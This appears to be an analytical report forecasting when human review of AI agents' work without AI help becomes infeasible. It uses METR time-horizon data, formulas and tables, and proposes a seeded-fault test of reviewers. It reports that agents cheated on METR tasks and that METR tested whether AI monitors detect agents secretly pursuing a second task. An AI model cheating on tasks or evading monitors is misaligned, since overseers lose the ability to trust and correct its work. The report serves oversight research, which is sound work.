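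Interviews can identify risks that nobody has measured yet, but they can't establish how likely those risks are. The report's likelihood ratings are judgements about the period before AI fully automates AI research. They are a reason to keep testing reviewers, but they don't show when current reviewers will fail.

### What is left for people

People still have to decide what the agent is for and what it may do. In auto mode, users can list the systems they trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current project as trusted. Clear limits matter because most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. If a user states which branches the agent may delete, for example, the classifier has less to infer.

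People also have to decide the cases that a reviewer passes to them. In one of the Codex tasks from Sun and colleagues, a classifier could reach 70% accuracy and find every positive case, or 80% accuracy and find only a third of them. The plan didn't specify which mattered more. Without the graph, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption afterwards. When it had the graph, Codex asked the user, who also chose accuracy. A hospital looking for a rare disease would have wanted the opposite, and nothing in the record could have settled which to choose.

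Auditing the AI reviewer may be the hardest job to keep doing well, because auditors must recognise faults that the AI missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Auditors would probably have to keep doing some hands-on work themselves.

Auditors also need the power to act on what they find. Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they also have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis that found a publicly named role for approving a model's temporary use before an audit is finished, but none for withdrawing it. Someone may hold that role without being publicly named, but an auditor who discovers that the reviewer has been missing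 faults needs to know who can stop the agents.

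## Forecasts: when review without AI help stops being feasible

One way to estimate when unaided review will stop being feasible is to multiply a time horizon by a review ratio, which gives hours of human review. The resulting dates depend on a few assumptions, some of which can move a date by more than a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14 before the update (METR, 2026). The human times are averages of successful attempts or, for some tasks, experts' estimates. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.

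In simplified form, the curve that METR fits to those scores gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ˢ)

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *s* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes *s* about 0.86. An agent would then still complete 36% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 23% of tasks four times as long. People can therefore receive finished work that is too long to review well before the horizon reaches that length.

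On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated".

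METR has since moved to harder tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

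#### How fast horizons double

The doubling time depends on which models are included. In METR's January data, it is 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. METR published those figures before it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results file, gives 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, and several later estimates are about four months.

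### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a reviewer has *B* hours for each task and works at a review ratio of *r*. The longest task she can review is

*H* = *B* / *r*

If today's horizon is *H*₀ and horizons double every *D* days, agents reach that length after

*D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀)

days. The logarithm counts the doublings between the two lengths.

The table starts from 16 hours on May 8, 2026, and gives the reviewer eight hours per task. The eight-hour budget and the three ratios are assumptions. A ratio of 0.1 is close to that for reviewing colleagues' code, 0.5 is within the rough range for grading PaperBench attempts, and 0.02 represents work that is unusually easy to check.

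| Review ratio | Longest task she can review | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 hours | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| 0.1 | 80 hours | End of November 2026 | Mid-February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 0.02 | 400 hours | June 2027 | Late November 2027 | November 2028 |

Halving the review ratio or doubling the hours available for review doubles the length of task a person can review, which delays the limit by one doubling time. Cutting the ratio from 0.1 to 0.02 makes review five times as fast, but at a four-month doubling time it delays the limit by only about nine months.

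If horizons double every 196 days, reviewers would have to become about 4 times as fast over a year to keep up without adding hours. They would have to become about 8 times as fast if horizons double every four months, and about 17 times as fast if they double every 89 days. One better interface might double reviewers' speed, but doubling it again every four months would take a series of such improvements, each of which would have to preserve reviewers' accuracy.

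Extrapolations like this have a short and discouraging record. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if their trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The same calculation from the Mythos figure gives March 2027 to March 2028, depending on the doubling time. In just over a year, the earliest projected date became more than a year and a half earlier.

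### How wrong the starting point could be

The dates vary by months across the confidence interval for Mythos alone. With a ratio of 0.1 and a four-month doubling time, the limit falls in mid-February 2027 for a starting point of 16 hours, early June 2027 for 8.5 hours, and mid-July 2026 for 55 hours. Across all three doubling times, the possible dates range from late June 2026 to the beginning of February 2028.

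The conclusion for a ratio of 0.5 is more robust. Even if the horizon was only 8.5 hours in May and doubled every 196 days, it would have passed 16 hours in early November.

#### How to count cheating

METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores cheating attempts. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours under a third treatment. If the horizon doubles every four months from METR's evaluation on June 26, it would reach the 80-hour limit in June 2027 starting from 11.3 hours, or in July 2026 starting from 71 hours. The 270-hour figure is already past the limit.

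For most purposes the lowest figure is the sensible one, since an agent that cheats hasn't done the task. But a reviewer still has to find out that it cheated, which may take longer than confirming an honest result. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs among the 1,000 or so that an evaluation produces, and several people then examine the flagged runs. So even the horizons in this forecast depend partly on AI-assisted review.

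#### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

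If people gave agents only tasks they complete 80% of the time, agents would reach the reviewer's limit about nine months later, assuming the typical fivefold gap in task length and a four-month doubling time. However, an unreliable agent also needs more checking, since someone has to identify its failures.

#### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them poor evidence about real work. METR itself lists several differences from real work, such as that mistakes in its tasks rarely carry a penalty, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

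Tasks that a program can score also need the least human review, because the same tests can check the agent's answer. METR has therefore measured horizons mainly on work that might not need a human reviewer. On work that only a person can judge, the review ratio is probably higher but the horizon is probably shorter, so the limit could come either sooner or later than the table shows.

Other fields seem to differ more in their starting horizons than in their growth rates. METR analysed nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found that absolute horizons differed widely but rates of improvement were generally similar to its original seven-month doubling time. In the formula, changing the starting horizon moves every date by the same amount, while changing the doubling time moves later dates more.

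Companies have recently begun to publish measurements from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in an update from November 2026, estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures, with each group at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is far below 16 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months over that period. At that rate, it would reach 80 hours around the end of 2028.

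Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads OpenAI's and Google's data more sceptically. The 80% horizons he estimates from the same models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one measured inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted.

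The rough curve through OpenAI's figures is consistent with his view at 80%, where the horizon goes from about 13 to 16 minutes. So agents may be getting much better at occasionally finishing long tasks while remaining about as unreliable as before on short ones. But the curve is based on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie well outside both. OpenAI's staff may also have given their agents different kinds of task as the models improved.

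Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

#### Whose hours

The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. Contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a horizon of 16 contractor hours could correspond to about one to three maintainer hours. A company that multiplies METR's horizon by a review ratio measured against its own experienced staff will date the limit 9 to 17 months too early if the horizon doubles every four months.

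The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The table converts these corrections into time, again assuming that horizons double every four months.

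| Change to the starting horizon | Size | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the Mythos interval | 1.9 times shorter | About 4 months later |
| High end of the Mythos interval | 3.4 times longer | About 7 months earlier |
| Error in the human times | 2.3 times either way | About 5 months either way |
| 80% success, typical gap | 5 times shorter | About 9 months later |
| 80% success, gap for Opus 4.5 | 11 times shorter | About 14 months later |
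| Naam's comparison with work at OpenAI | 33 times shorter | About 20 months later |

Naam compares two 80% horizons, so his 20 months would add to the delay from requiring 80% success. Accepting both corrections would move the expected limit for a ratio of 0.1 from February 2027 to the second half of 2029. This delay is substantial, but it comes from reducing the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

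### Whether the trend will hold

The doubling time seems better established than the horizons themselves. It changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time would shift the date of reaching the 80-hour limit by about four weeks. But the reanalysis couldn't test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

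Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises at a nearly even rate outside that range. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

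Models improved faster after that easy stretch, even though the doublings had become harder, which suggests that the historical trend does not exaggerate progress. By the figures Lee gives, the best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes), and each doubling took about six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (12 hours), each doubling took a little over three months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, so the second figure could be anywhere from about two to five months.

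#### If AI speeds up its own development

Growth could speed up further if AI systems help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

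Those scores come from an index of many benchmarks, not from time horizons. Applying the same speedup to time horizons would cut a four-month doubling time to about nine weeks, but it would count part of the acceleration twice, because the four-month figures are already based partly on models from this period.

Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how differently people reacted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI self-improvement, in 2027. A sceptic of such scenarios complained that the report leaves out too much.

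In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

A modest acceleration or slowdown would change the forecast dates less than this disagreement suggests. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 400-hour limit arrives in August 2027 instead of November. If each later one takes 10% more time, the limit arrives in March 2028. The 80-hour limit is only 2.3 doublings from the starting point, so its date shifts by a few weeks.

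### The reviewer's hours and the ratio

#### How many hours a reviewer has

An eight-hour budget means a person spends a full working day on one run, which OpenAI's researchers couldn't do for all their agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language article on OpenAI's November update, agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. More than two-thirds of the researchers run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth run at least 16.

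A researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour that her agents ran. If she split her eight hours evenly between four tasks, she would have two hours for each. At a ratio of 0.1, she could review tasks of up to 20 hours, and the horizon would have passed that length by July 2026 at any of the three doubling times.

OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 45 minutes, so most people don't give agents the longest tasks the models could do. The formula gives the date when review becomes infeasible for people who use agents to their limits. Everyone else will reach that point later, or never if they keep choosing short tasks.

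Usage data may not show the limit approaching either. At the speed researchers have measured on shorter work, an agent could finish a task that takes a person 80 hours in under ten, so a company could pass the limit without any of its agents running longer than that.

#### Whether the ratio stays the same

The table assumes that the review ratio is the same for long and short tasks. If the ratio were instead 0.1 at 16 hours and halved each time tasks became four times as long, perhaps because long projects contain more routine work, the reviewer could handle tasks of 400 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the limit would then move from February to late November 2027. If the ratio doubled instead of halving, she could handle tasks of only about 47 hours, and the limit would arrive in mid-November 2026.

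If review takes a fixed number of hours however long the task is, as it nearly does for a formal proof that a computer checks, tasks never become too long to review without AI help. The way the ratio of review time to task length changes as tasks get longer could therefore move the forecast date as much as most of the disputes about METR's chart. Nobody has yet measured this for agents' runs, but it would be easier to settle than most of those disputes, since it needs only reviewers, a clock and records of different lengths.

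Even a good measurement of the ratio would cover only the time people need to review the work, not how well they judge it. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, although one doubted that his advantage in picking research ideas would last long. As long as they are right, they will probably run out of time for unaided review before the work exceeds their ability to judge it.

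### What developers have committed to

According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, and to have made its models much harder to steal, by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. The plan ties these safeguards to the speed of research, not to whether people can still evaluate a run.

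The threshold is also hard to apply because it depends on a disputed estimate. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's best estimate in November was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

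UK AISI addresses human review more directly. It expects current oversight to erode before newer methods are mature enough to compensate, and it urges developers to measure their exposure and develop fallbacks. Neither UK AISI nor the published safety plan that assigns much of the work to AI judges names a level at which people can no longer evaluate AI work.

### A trigger based on catching faults

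A company could measure this failure directly instead of forecasting when it will happen. It could plant faults in runs of increasing length, give reviewers a fixed amount of time and no AI help, and count how many faults they catch. Before starting, it would set the catch rate below which unaided review no longer counts as a safeguard for runs of a given length. A count is harder to dispute than an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and the company could publish it without revealing how its models work.

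The required catch rate should depend on how many misses the company can tolerate. If it expects *N* runs a year, a share *f* of them contain a serious fault, and it can tolerate *M* misses, reviewers must catch at least

*c* = 1 − *M* / (*N* × *f*)

of the faults. With 1,000 runs, a serious fault in one of every hundred and two tolerable misses, they must catch 80%. If the company doubled its number of runs without making its agents more reliable, they would have to catch 90%.

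#### How large the test has to be

A team with a true catch rate somewhat below 80% could catch 40 of 50 seeded faults by luck, so that score wouldn't be convincing evidence of an 80% rate. A team whose true rate is exactly 80% would catch 45 or more only about 5% of the time, so 45 is a reasonable pass mark. A team that catches 90% of faults would still fail about four times in ten, while one that catches 95% would nearly always pass. The company could avoid many of these failures by planting more faults, though that would cost more.

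If each run contains one fault and takes eight hours to review, reviewing enough runs to cover 50 faults takes 400 hours. Doing this for four run lengths takes 1,600 hours. The reviewers also need runs without faults. If only one run in ten contained a fault, the review for each length would take 4,000 hours.

The company can avoid most of that expense by planting the faults among runs that its staff already have to review. The clean runs then cost nothing extra, but the company must remove any planted faults that reviewers miss.

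#### Which faults and which lengths

The faults should include kinds of harm that no single action reveals. A reviewer might catch nearly every command that deletes a database but miss a paused backup or a series of payments that adds up to too much. If the company averaged the catch rates for all faults, high rates on the easy ones could obscure low rates on the others. It would do better to set a separate pass mark for each kind of fault and act as soon as reviewers fall below any of them.

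If the company tests review only on runs as long as agents handle today, it will discover a failure when it is already relying on review. If it also tests runs twice as long, a failure there leaves it about one doubling time to prepare, or four months at the recent rate. The 4,000-hour version of the test would take six reviewers about that long, so the company would have to start early or plant the faults in ordinary work.

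#### What happens when reviewers fail

The company should also decide beforehand what it will do when reviewers fail the test. It could limit unaided review to shorter runs, require agents to stop at points where a person can check the work, or restrict what the agents can access. Or it could use an AI reviewer, but only one that has passed the same test on the same runs.

METR tested AI monitors by giving agents a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one and having another model flag the runs in which they pursued it. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. Researchers could give the same records to people with a time limit, then repeat the comparison as runs get longer.

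A seeded-fault test provides stronger evidence when reviewers fail than when they pass. If reviewers miss half of the planted faults, the company has good reason to stop relying on those reviewers, but even reviewers who catch nearly all of the faults might miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. The company can reduce this risk by adding faults from each new incident to the test and by having people outside the review team invent others.
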